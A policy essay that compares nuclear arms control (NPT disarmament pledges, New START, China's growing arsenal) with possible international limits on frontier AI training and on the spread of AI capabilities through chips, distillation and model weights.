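Article VI of the NPT is one sentence long. In it, every member promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article sets no numerical limits or deadlines and requires no inspections.

American officials have disagreed about how much disarmament Article VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty requires. At a congressional hearing in 2012, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013), the former assistant secretary of state Stephen Rademaker argued that the United States had already complied by negotiating one treaty after another with Moscow. He quoted a 1969 White House memo that described the article as "an essentially hortatory statement". Thomas Graham, who had represented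 the Clinton administration on arms control, thought the history mattered more than the wording. He said that countries that accepted a permanently inferior military position wanted something in return, above all a ban on nuclear tests. The International Court of Justice came closer to Graham's view in 1996. In a nonbinding opinion, its judges advised unanimously that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them.

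Non-nuclear states had their best chance to bargain in 1995. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. They made it permanent, and the nuclear-weapon states made new disarmament pledges as part of the same package. Reif (2013) finds it hard to believe that the others would have agreed to this if the nuclear-weapon states had denied any duty to disarm. But once the treaty was permanent, the non-nuclear states lost their leverage, since they could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

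The review conference of 2000 adopted thirteen "practical steps", including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals. The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. The nuclear powers have a poor record on the more specific pledges:

| Year | Pledge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Finish a test ban treaty by 1996 | Negotiators finished it on time, but nine states whose ratification it needs are holding out, including the United States, Russia and China |
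| 1995 | Negotiate a ban on producing bomb material | Talks never properly began |
| 2000 | Bring START II into force and preserve the ABM Treaty | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect |
| 2010 | Make further cuts in all types of nuclear weapons | New START reduced deployed long-range weapons, but its limits ended in February 2026 |

### How disarmament could affect proliferation

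A broken promise to disarm does not necessarily lead anyone to build a bomb. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) examines the possible links separately. In a direct link, one state's nuclear weapons prompt another to acquire its own. In an indirect link, a state that doesn't want the bomb grows resentful and stops helping to enforce the rules, for instance by refusing the Additional Protocol or opposing sanctions. That makes it easier for some other state to build one.

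Knopf's Belfer Center summary for policymakers, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, lists five factors that could create or prevent links between disarmament and nonproliferation: security, bargaining within the NPT, norms about nuclear weapons, domestic politics and the psychology of leaders. Knopf thinks a sense of unfairness is the most powerful influence. People who believe the other side has broken a bargain often react emotionally, and may withhold cooperation even when that harms their own interests. Non-nuclear states could do this by refusing the duties that inspectors and exporters are asking them to accept beyond those in the original treaty.

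Critics say that governments seek the bomb because of regional enemies, whether or not the nuclear powers disarm. Knopf replies that the regional enemy is sometimes a nuclear power, as China is for India. Since the critics' argument does not hold everywhere, he infers that disarmament and proliferation are probably linked, though the strength of the link varies. India's case is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because India wanted a bomb in response to China having one, and there is little reason to think that a somewhat smaller Chinese arsenal would have removed that motive.

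Disarmament could even encourage proliferation. Rademaker told Congress that American nuclear weapons are the strongest tool of nonproliferation because they protect rich, technically advanced allies that could otherwise build their own. Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution said at the same hearing that most of the thirty or so countries able to run a weapons programme are close American allies. But Knopf found in a separate project that allies judge an American guarantee more by the quality of the relationship and regular consultation than by the number of warheads. He expects serious steps towards disarmament to help nonproliferation modestly overall.

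### Testing the effect of the American arsenal

In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig used data to look for the link. He found no evidence that the size of the American arsenal affects whether other states explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, whether they export sensitive nuclear technology, or how they vote on proliferation in the UN Security Council.

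He had submitted an earlier version to the House Armed Services Committee in 2012, with its full tables. For the first three outcomes he followed every non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2000 and estimated how its yearly risk of starting each stage varied with the number of American warheads, which ranged from 6 in 1945 to 31,255 in 1967. He also took account of each state's wealth, industry, military rivalries and type of government, and of the calendar year. For the votes he used 375 votes by 75 countries on 25 resolutions. His coefficients and their margins of error translate into these effects:

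| Outcome | Estimated change for each 1,000 additional US warheads | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| State explores nuclear weapons | −6% | −13% to +2% |
| State pursues them | −2% | −11% to +8% |
| State acquires them | −7% | −18% to +5% |
| Supplier gives sensitive assistance (odds) | −1% | −8% to +6% |
| Country votes for a nonproliferation resolution (odds) | −1% | −4% to +2% |

Every range includes zero, so none of the estimates is statistically distinguishable from no effect. But the ranges still allow large effects when the cuts are large. If the true effect on pursuit were at the top of its range, a cut of 10,000 warheads would reduce the risk by about half (e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47), and if it were at the bottom, the same cut would about triple the risk (e^1.16 ≈ 3.2). The United States has cut more than 20,000 warheads since 1967, so the data cannot rule out an important effect in either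 direction.

Part of the difficulty is that proliferation is rare, and Kroenig's data include only nine cases of a state acquiring the bomb. The size of the American arsenal is also the same for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed at the same time. Controlling for the calendar year removes a steady trend but not a sudden shift, such as the tightening of export controls in the 1970s.

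Kroenig did find a few significant relationships. States without an American alliance were about 9 percent less likely to explore nuclear weapons for each 1,000 additional American warheads, although this result did not hold when he measured the arsenal differently. American allies were more likely to explore nuclear weapons while the United States was cutting its arsenal. After 1968, suppliers were less likely to share sensitive technology when the American arsenal was larger. All three results count against the idea that disarmament discourages proliferation, but running dozens of tests usually produces some significant results by chance.

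Another sceptic, a former American official, noted in New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* that proliferation problems had worsened over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals shrank sharply. This is good evidence that cuts alone do not stop proliferation, but it does not show that they make no difference. Kroenig's table dates Pakistan's pursuit of the bomb to 1972 and North Korea's to 1980, before most of the cuts.

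Knopf mainly objects that the number of warheads is the wrong measure. He argues that non-nuclear states look for policies, such as ratifying the test ban, that show whether the nuclear powers intend to keep their weapons forever. A country could scrap thousands of old warheads while planning to keep the rest indefinitely. Kroenig accepts that his measures may be too crude to detect effects on norms and diplomacy, but he doubts that a friendlier conference matters much if the same number of states build bombs.

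### What disarmament bought in 2010, and the argument of 2026

The best evidence that arms control affects nonproliferation diplomacy comes from the 2010 review conference, held a month after Washington and Moscow signed New START. In testimony in the hearing record, the political scientist Scott Sagan cited a study in which Harald Müller, a member of the German delegation, analysed the speeches. Every state Müller surveyed except Iran praised New START. When Iran tried to derail the conference, Egypt and Brazil helped persuade it to relent. The final document encouraged all members to accept the Additional Protocol. A year later, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members should normally sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that had accepted the protocol or a comparable regional arrangement.

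Arms control was not the only reason for this success, since the United States also had to back a conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons to win Egypt's support. The goodwill also had limits. The subcommittee's chairman, Michael Turner, pointed out that four days after New START took effect, Russia's foreign minister said the possibilities for further sanctions on Iran were exhausted.

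In 2026 the nuclear-weapon states had no new treaty to offer. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes how all five forced the removal of language asking them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. They also removed milder requests for more openness about their arsenals. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) quotes the draft's remaining call for "constructive dialogue" that could "facilitate future arms control discussions". This is weaker than Article VI of the NPT, which already requires negotiations.

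Non-nuclear states fought the weaker wording but could not restore the original. They had more success on testing, where the great majority kept a passage supporting the test ban treaty and opposing any return to nuclear explosions, despite strong American objections. Non-nuclear states also wanted reassurance that nuclear-armed states would not attack them, but the draft did not provide it, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The conference broke down over Iran, so its failure is poor evidence that anger about disarmament has made the NPT unworkable.

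Review conferences can succeed even when arsenals are large. Chatham House recalls that the 1985 conference reached consensus when stockpiles were near their Cold War peak, because Washington and Moscow chose to cooperate on nonproliferation despite their rivalry. The 2015 conference failed while New START was in force. Relations between the leading powers seem to matter more than warhead numbers, at least for enforcement. Russia and China now obstruct nonproliferation sanctions they once supported, according to a Quincy Institute brief. Worse relations could explain both that obstruction and the end of the ceilings on arsenals, without either having caused the other.

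The evidence therefore suggests that disarmament makes states somewhat more willing to support inspections and export rules. Very little evidence shows that it changes a determined government's decision to build a bomb. A bipartisan American commission reached much the same view in 2009. According to Reif, it doubted that unilateral American cuts would influence North Korea or Iran, but warned that other countries might stop supporting nonproliferation if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps.

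### How a third arsenal affects a ceiling for two

The opposite dependence starts with arithmetic. Suppose two rivals each accept a ceiling of 1,550 warheads, and a third state that has accepted no limit could use its weapons against either. The threat each rival faces grows by the third state's arsenal divided by the ceiling:

| Third state's warheads | Total each rival faces | Increase |
|---|---|---|
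| 0 | 1,550 | – |
| 200 | 1,750 | 13% |
| 620 | 2,170 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2,550 | 65% |
| 1,500 | 3,050 | 97% |

Planners can treat 13 percent more warheads as part of the uncertainty they already live with, but they are much less likely to ignore a near doubling. Keeping other states from getting the bomb therefore makes it easier for the leading nuclear powers to accept lower limits. If ten more countries had each built 200 warheads, as pessimists in Kennedy's day might have expected, their combined total would have exceeded either side's New START limit. They would not all have been hostile to the same rival, but Washington and Moscow would have had to consider many more combinations of enemies.

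Two nuclear rivals cannot agree on stable limits if each insists on matching the other's arsenal plus that of a third state. If the rivals' arsenals are *A* and *B* and the third state's is *C*, then *A* has to equal *B* + *C* and *B* has to equal *A* + *C*, which is possible only if *C* is zero. If both rivals start at 1,550 warheads and the third state has 600, the first rival would go to 2,150, the second would respond with 2,750, and the buildup would continue without end. A ceiling on the two rivals therefore requires at least one of them to accept fewer warheads than the other two states have combined.

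Lower ceilings also make small arsenals more important, so successful arms control between the leaders can make it easier for a third state to catch up with them. An arsenal of 300 warheads is 5 percent of START I's limit of 6,000, but 19 percent of a limit of 1,550. Schake warned in 2012 that if the United States went down to 300 deployed warheads, other countries might see a chance to match or overtake it.

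### British and French missiles

The Soviet Union raised this problem decades before the United States did. When the two signed SALT I in 1972, Britain and France had nine missile submarines in service or under construction. Moscow declared that if they built more, it would have the right to add the same number to its own fleet. Washington rejected the claim.

British and French forces mattered more in the talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, because the proposed limits were much lower. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only 162 such missiles in Europe, the same number that Britain and France had together. The United States wanted zero on both sides and refused to count its allies' weapons. By Andropov's count, the American proposal would have left NATO with 162 missiles and the Soviet Union with none.

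Yet in the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate its ground-launched intermediate-range missiles even though the treaty did not cover British and French missiles. It still had thousands of long-range warheads that could reach London and Paris, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement. A third arsenal therefore makes a limit harder to accept, but leaders can still accept one as long as they have weapons to spare and think the treaty is worth the concession.

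The United States and Russia have a smaller margin over other nuclear states today. SIPRI estimates that in January 2025 Britain had about 225 warheads and France 290. Their combined total is a third of New START's limit, although the comparison is rough because the limit covered only deployed warheads. France has since announced an expansion. Russia's demand to include both countries is therefore easier to justify now than it was in 1972.

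### China's build-up

China is the third state that worries Washington. When New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and could exceed 1,000 by 2030 (RFE/RL, *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires*, 2026). The Pentagon's December 2025 report gave similar figures, with the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. In the table above, Rubio's figures correspond to a rise from 13 percent to about 40, and then to 65. Most Chinese warheads are probably in storage rather than on missiles, so the immediate threat is smaller than these percentages suggest.

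Rubio argued that China's build-up had made two-sided arms control obsolete. How far that is true depends on what the United States aims its weapons at. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Optimal Deterrence* explains that many are aimed at the other side's nuclear forces, so the United States needs more weapons as its enemies build more. China has built about 320 new silos. If destroying each one takes two warheads, the United States would need 640 to cover them all, or 41 percent of New START's limit on deployed warheads. A Hoover Institution publication accordingly says that the United States may need a larger deployed arsenal if China keeps building.

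If American nuclear weapons are only for retaliation, China's silos hardly affect how many the United States needs. Suppose the United States wanted to be able to deliver 200 warheads on China after suffering an attack. It would need the same 200 whether China had 100 silos or 320, unless China could destroy more of the American force first. That is unlikely for now because American submarines at sea are very hard to find. The Carnegie Endowment argues more broadly that if nobody can win a nuclear war, the power of the American arsenal remains undiminished. Trump, Putin and Xi reaffirmed at Shenzhen that nobody can win one, but American planners still prepare to destroy enemy forces.

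China's growth was only one reason New START ended without a successor. Russia had stopped inspections, and Washington let Putin's offer of another year lapse even though the extra year would have changed little about China. Thomas Countryman, chairman of the Arms Control Association, wants China in future agreements but warned that insisting on three-way talks first could become an excuse for Washington and Moscow to do nothing.

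China has rejected such talks since Trump first proposed them in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026). China proposes instead that nuclear-armed states promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. Its stated reason for rejecting talks is that its arsenal, estimated at 620 warheads, is not on the same level as those of the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each (Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026)). The gap gives China less motive to accept limits, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

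Other disputes have also affected contacts. American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Arms Control Today reports that Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that China had responded to a request to stop building weapons by asking whether the United States would cut 2,000 of its own. If that account is accurate, China has stated a condition for stopping, though a very demanding one. Such a cut would leave the United States with about 3,200 warheads, still five times as many as China.

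### States under neither set of limits

The NPT recognises China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states, but none of them has ever accepted a ceiling on its arsenal. Four other nuclear-armed states have neither recognition under the treaty nor a ceiling.

| State | Position under the NPT | Treaty ceiling on its arsenal | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia | Nuclear-weapon states | Until February 2026 | About 5,200 and 5,500 |
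| China | Nuclear-weapon state | Never | 600 |
| France, Britain | Nuclear-weapon states | Never | 290 and 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel | Never joined | Never | 180, 170 and 90 |
| North Korea | Withdrawal disputed | Never | 50 |

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have about 490 warheads between them, or 4 percent of the world's total. They can build more without exceeding any numerical limit, although UN sanctions forbid North Korea's programme.

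The test ban treaty is the main attempt to cover all of these states with one rule, which would bind every member equally whether it had 5,000 warheads or none. Sagan regards the treaty as both a disarmament and a nonproliferation measure, because it would stop newcomers from proving that a first design works and make it harder for India and Pakistan to develop hydrogen bombs or smaller battlefield weapons. The leaders' conduct has also influenced other states' decisions about the treaty. Indonesia announced in 2010 that it would ratify, citing New START and changes in American nuclear policy, and ratified in 2012. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and the treaty cannot take effect without them.

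### When a newcomer becomes a peer

Neither track has a procedure for a state whose small arsenal grows to match those of the leading powers. Under the NPT, China's legal position is the same with 200 warheads as with 1,500. The leading powers could most easily have offered a ceiling when China had 200. But that would have preserved an American advantage of nearly eight to one in deployed weapons, and China had no reason to accept. By the time China has 1,500, it may be willing to bargain as an equal, but its rivals will probably have expanded their arsenals too.

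The terms would be hard to agree on even if all three wanted a treaty. An equal limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its present stockpile, while a freeze at current levels would keep it in third place. Kimball proposes a verified freeze on the long-range launchers of all five nuclear-weapon states, and in Arms Control Today adds a pledge not to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers. The states would not need to agree on a ratio, but China would give up the most growth. Inspections would also be riskier for China than for the others, because an attacker who learned the location of a few hundred weapons could hope to destroy most of them.

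Naval treaties between the world wars used both ratios and flexible limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to either Britain or the United States. It came to resent the ratio and left the system at the end of 1936. By then, Britain, France and the United States had agreed on a new treaty with a clause that let them exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did. They used the clause in 1938 to allow larger battleships.

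A similar clause could let Washington and Moscow restore their ceilings without waiting for Beijing. It might allow each to add one warhead for every Chinese warhead above 1,000. If China reached 1,500, both ceilings would rise from 1,550 to 2,050. The United States would then face 3,550 Russian and Chinese warheads, up from 2,550, and its own arsenal would equal 58 percent of that combined total, down from 61 percent. The clause would preserve inspections in Russia and make each side's response to China predictable, though it would not give Washington parity with both rivals combined.

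## What a frontier limit and a diffusion limit would each restrict in AI

China needed about sixty years after its first nuclear test to build the 600 warheads that now complicate any limit on American and Russian arsenals. In AI, Chinese developers have usually matched the best American model within a year. Rules for leaders and rules for newcomers would therefore affect each other much sooner in AI than they did in nuclear policy.

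A frontier limit is one that the leading developers or their governments accept on their own most advanced work. It has to specify the parties, a quantity they can measure, and a ceiling on that quantity. Like New START, it binds only its parties.

A diffusion limit is meant to stop more actors from reaching a given capability. It has to specify that capability and restrict the ways of getting it, so it mostly constrains those who hold what followers need, such as chips or model weights. A cap on training compute that applied to every developer in the world would be both a frontier limit and a diffusion limit.

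### What a frontier limit could cap

The simplest frontier limit is a cap on training compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a cap below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

A cap on training compute at current levels might leave AI progressing at slightly more than half its current pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 tests into a single scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. It estimates that models would still gain about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant. That estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the share of progress that would continue might be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

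Another possible limit is on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for AI companies. His counterpart at Anthropic replied in December with that company's own figures. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures the result of pretraining, so a limit on it would also cover gains from better methods, which a compute cap misses.

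But pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error on tasks such as writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index, so the gap amounts to roughly a year and a half of progress. SALT I had the same weakness, because it capped launchers but not the warheads on each missile. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

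Governments could instead cap what a model can do in tests, such as how well it breaks into computer systems. Such a cap would target the danger most directly. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the instructions, software and computing power testers give the model. Two governments could therefore get different results from the same model.

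Finally, a frontier limit could restrict how a company uses its strongest models internally, especially for AI research. Kaplan wants to pace the frontier to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and a company can start such self-improvement without releasing anything. This limit would be the hardest of the four to verify, because inspectors would have to see what the company's researchers were doing.

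### What a diffusion limit could block

Each route by which a capability can reach a follower calls for a different restriction.

| Route | What the follower gets | What a limit would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Compute to train its own model | Sales and smuggling |
| Renting computing | The same compute, with no chips changing hands | Whom data centres serve |
| Stealing weights | The finished model | Access to the developer's computers |
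| Downloading published weights | The finished model, along with everyone else | The developer's right to publish |
| Distillation | Answers to train on | Who may use a model, and how heavily |

Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

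How much of a large model's ability a distilled model keeps depends on the skill. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics test and 71.5 percent on a set of hard science questions. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science, and one with 32 billion scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent. A small model can therefore learn a narrow skill from a large one more easily than broad knowledge. This is reassuring for a diffusion limit only if the dangerous capability needs broad knowledge, as biological work probably does.

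Ideas also spread, and they are harder to restrict than any item in the table. Researchers change employers, and outsiders reconstruct methods from what a company publishes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of both weights and "algorithmic secrets" among the open research questions.

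### Absolute danger and relative lead

A model that gives serious help with a biological weapon is dangerous however far it trails the leading models, so the threshold is absolute, as it is for a country's first nuclear bomb. A six-month lead may give a country a military or economic advantage even if none of its models could help a terrorist, but that advantage is relative and disappears once a rival catches up.

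Suppose a dangerous skill appears at a score of 320 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. All three would have the skill, but a rule for frontier models might cover only Claude. If the skill appeared at 350 instead, only Claude of the three would have it, and a frontier limit could still keep the others from learning it from Claude.

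A general score does not correspond neatly to any real danger, because a model may be weak overall but strong in the one skill that matters. The threshold is also harder to locate than it was for nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that no particular capability separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent, whereas a power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium.

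### Where the nuclear comparison changes

Advanced chips are scarce, like enrichment plants, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China account for more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The similarity to enrichment plants weakens once someone has trained a model.

A developer whose model weights are copied still has the model, as does anyone who passes on a copy, whereas a country that gives away 25 kg of highly enriched uranium has that much less. Klyman and Piliero point out that recipients can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

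A first bomb also requires a roughly constant amount of material. Centrifuges made uranium cheaper to enrich but did not reduce the amount a bomb needs. The compute needed for a given AI capability, however, falls every year. If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen threefold a year, the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg would have dropped to about 0.3 kg in four years, and inspectors would have had to account for amounts they now ignore.

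*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) draws the same conclusion for computing, and says that monitors have to watch more and more hardware over time or a great deal from the start. Chips are also getting cheaper per calculation, so more buyers can afford the required compute.

### How long a head start lasts

Suppose a leader first reaches a capability with an amount of training compute *C_L*, and the compute required then falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it is *C_L* ÷ *gᵗ*. A follower with compute *C_F* can train such a model once the requirement has fallen to *C_F*, so the delay in years is:

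t = ln(C_L / C_F) ÷ ln(g)

If the leader used ten times what the follower has, the delay is about 2.1 years when *g* is 3 and exactly one year when *g* is 10. The table gives the delay in years for other cases.

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

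Restricting chips therefore has diminishing returns. When *g* is 10, widening the gap from 10 to 100 adds a year, and adding another year requires widening it to 1,000.

Published estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of about 3 or 4, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. More recent estimates tend to be higher.

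Ho and colleagues first measured how much extra compute improves a model when its developer changes nothing else. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models for this and found an average gain of 0.168 units each time compute rose by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). At constant compute, the best models improved by 0.297 units a year, so:

g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which Llama generation they used. The first two gave 5 and 4, and the third gave 20.

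Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence, including the reinforcement learning that most studies leave out, and gives an estimate of about 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

The highest estimate is for catching up, which is the rate the formula requires. Followers can use published discoveries and the outputs of stronger models, neither of which the first developer had. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached each of a dozen capability levels. The median level gave a *g* of 16, and a weighted average gave almost 60. Scher expected a *g* of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

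Scher's results for single levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. But the same critic predicted that the compute needed for one level would fall about 13-fold in a year. A *g* of 3 therefore looks low for followers. A *g* of 10 is a reasonable central figure, but plans based on it should allow for a delay half or twice as long.

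A single *g* may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that save more compute the larger the model is. In one example from the study, cited in Epoch AI's review, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a small follower benefits less than the formula assumes and takes longer to catch up. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, and the study extrapolates from them to 10²³. The review adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

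Most of these estimates also rest on data from before 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Some of that speedup could reflect a higher *g*. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was instead applying two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power at once. If so, progress could slow again after the burst.

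### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI found in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put their average lag at three months, and a later one covering models since January 2026 put it at four. In Raschka's figures, which are the most recent, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

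The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. All of these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so followers could be further behind the frontier than they appear.

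A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. The four-month gap for open-weight models corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain 8 points, so it was probably moving faster than usual.

Seven months is less than the one year that the formula gives for a tenfold gap with *g* at 10. The main reason is probably that a follower's compute does not stay constant. If it grows by a factor of *h* each year, the formula becomes:

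t = ln(C_L / C_F) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h))

The *International AI Safety Report* says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With *h* at 5, *g* at 10 and a tenfold gap, the delay is 0.59 years, or about seven months. The close match is partly luck. *Keeping up with the GPTs* supports a gap of about tenfold, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, combined, but other Chinese developers have more compute than those two.

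### If two leaders froze and everyone else kept going

Imagine that the two leading developers agree to stop at their present level. They train nothing stronger, but they go on selling the models they have. A third developer, which has signed nothing, has a tenth of the compute that the leaders used. It catches up with them after:

| | Follower's compute grows fivefold a year | Follower's compute stays constant |
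|---|---|---|
| g = 10 | 7 months | 12 months |
| g = 3 | 10 months | 25 months |

The leaders would probably start to doubt the freeze before then, because they would see the follower catching up. The table also shows that if a diffusion limit kept the follower's compute constant, through controls on chips and rented computing, the freeze would last another 5 months with *g* at 10 and another 15 months with *g* at 3.

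Without such controls, a rich follower doesn't have to wait for better methods. Finke considers a state outside an agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt frontier data centre would take 12 months.

The freeze would hardly slow the follower's progress toward the leaders' level, because it could still read their research, hire their staff and train on their models' answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that this last method, distillation, can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction is threefold, a follower with constant compute would reach the leaders' level a year sooner when *g* is 3 and almost six months sooner when *g* is 10. (Scher's higher figures for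 *g* already include some of this reduction.) The leaders could prevent distillation by withdrawing their models from sale, but that would be a diffusion limit.

Beyond the frozen level, the follower has nobody to copy. Suppose a dangerous capability requires ten times the leaders' present compute with today's methods. Without a freeze, if *g* were 10 and everyone's compute grew fivefold a year, the leaders would reach it in seven months and the follower, which starts with a hundredth of the compute it needs, would reach it in 14.

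If the leaders freeze, the follower will be the first to reach the capability. It still needs only 14 months if its methods improve as fast as before, or 20 if *g* drops to 3 because it has to make its own discoveries. The freeze would delay the capability's first appearance by 7 to 13 months and the follower's arrival by up to six. A frontier limit can therefore slow the spread of capabilities the leaders don't yet have, but it does nothing about dangerous ones they had already reached when they stopped.

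How far *g* would drop is uncertain. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, and companies with less compute are unlikely to innovate faster. That suggests followers would slow down without someone to learn from. But a freeze on training would not necessarily stop the leaders' researchers from working on more efficient methods. If they kept publishing, followers would benefit at once. If they kept the results secret, the leaders could jump ahead as soon as the freeze ended.

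### Cases that test the definitions

A frontier limit would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, because its developer, Moonshot, is months behind the frontier. A diffusion limit would cover it if it had the dangerous capability, but only a rule that applied before 4 November could have made a difference. The delay formula no longer applies to the model's users, because they don't need to train anything. They can have the capability as soon as they have hardware that can run the model.

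**Stolen weights.** Theft also cuts the delay to almost nothing for the thief, however large the gap in compute. Preventing it falls under a diffusion limit, although the leaders have to do the work. A frontier limit would help indirectly, because nobody can steal a model that the leaders haven't trained. Stolen research secrets are less useful than weights, because the thief still needs chips and time for a training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* assumes that a run takes about three months.

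A diffusion limit that covers only the sale of chips can fail even if nobody smuggles any, because companies can rent chips in other countries. In the formula, *C_F* is the compute that a follower can use, whoever owns it. Suppose an export ban holds a company to a tenth of the leader's compute, but the company rents enough abroad to reach half. With *g* at 10, its delay falls from 12 months to less than four. Rented chips could also help a leader get around a frontier limit, so records of who uses which data centre would help enforce both limits.

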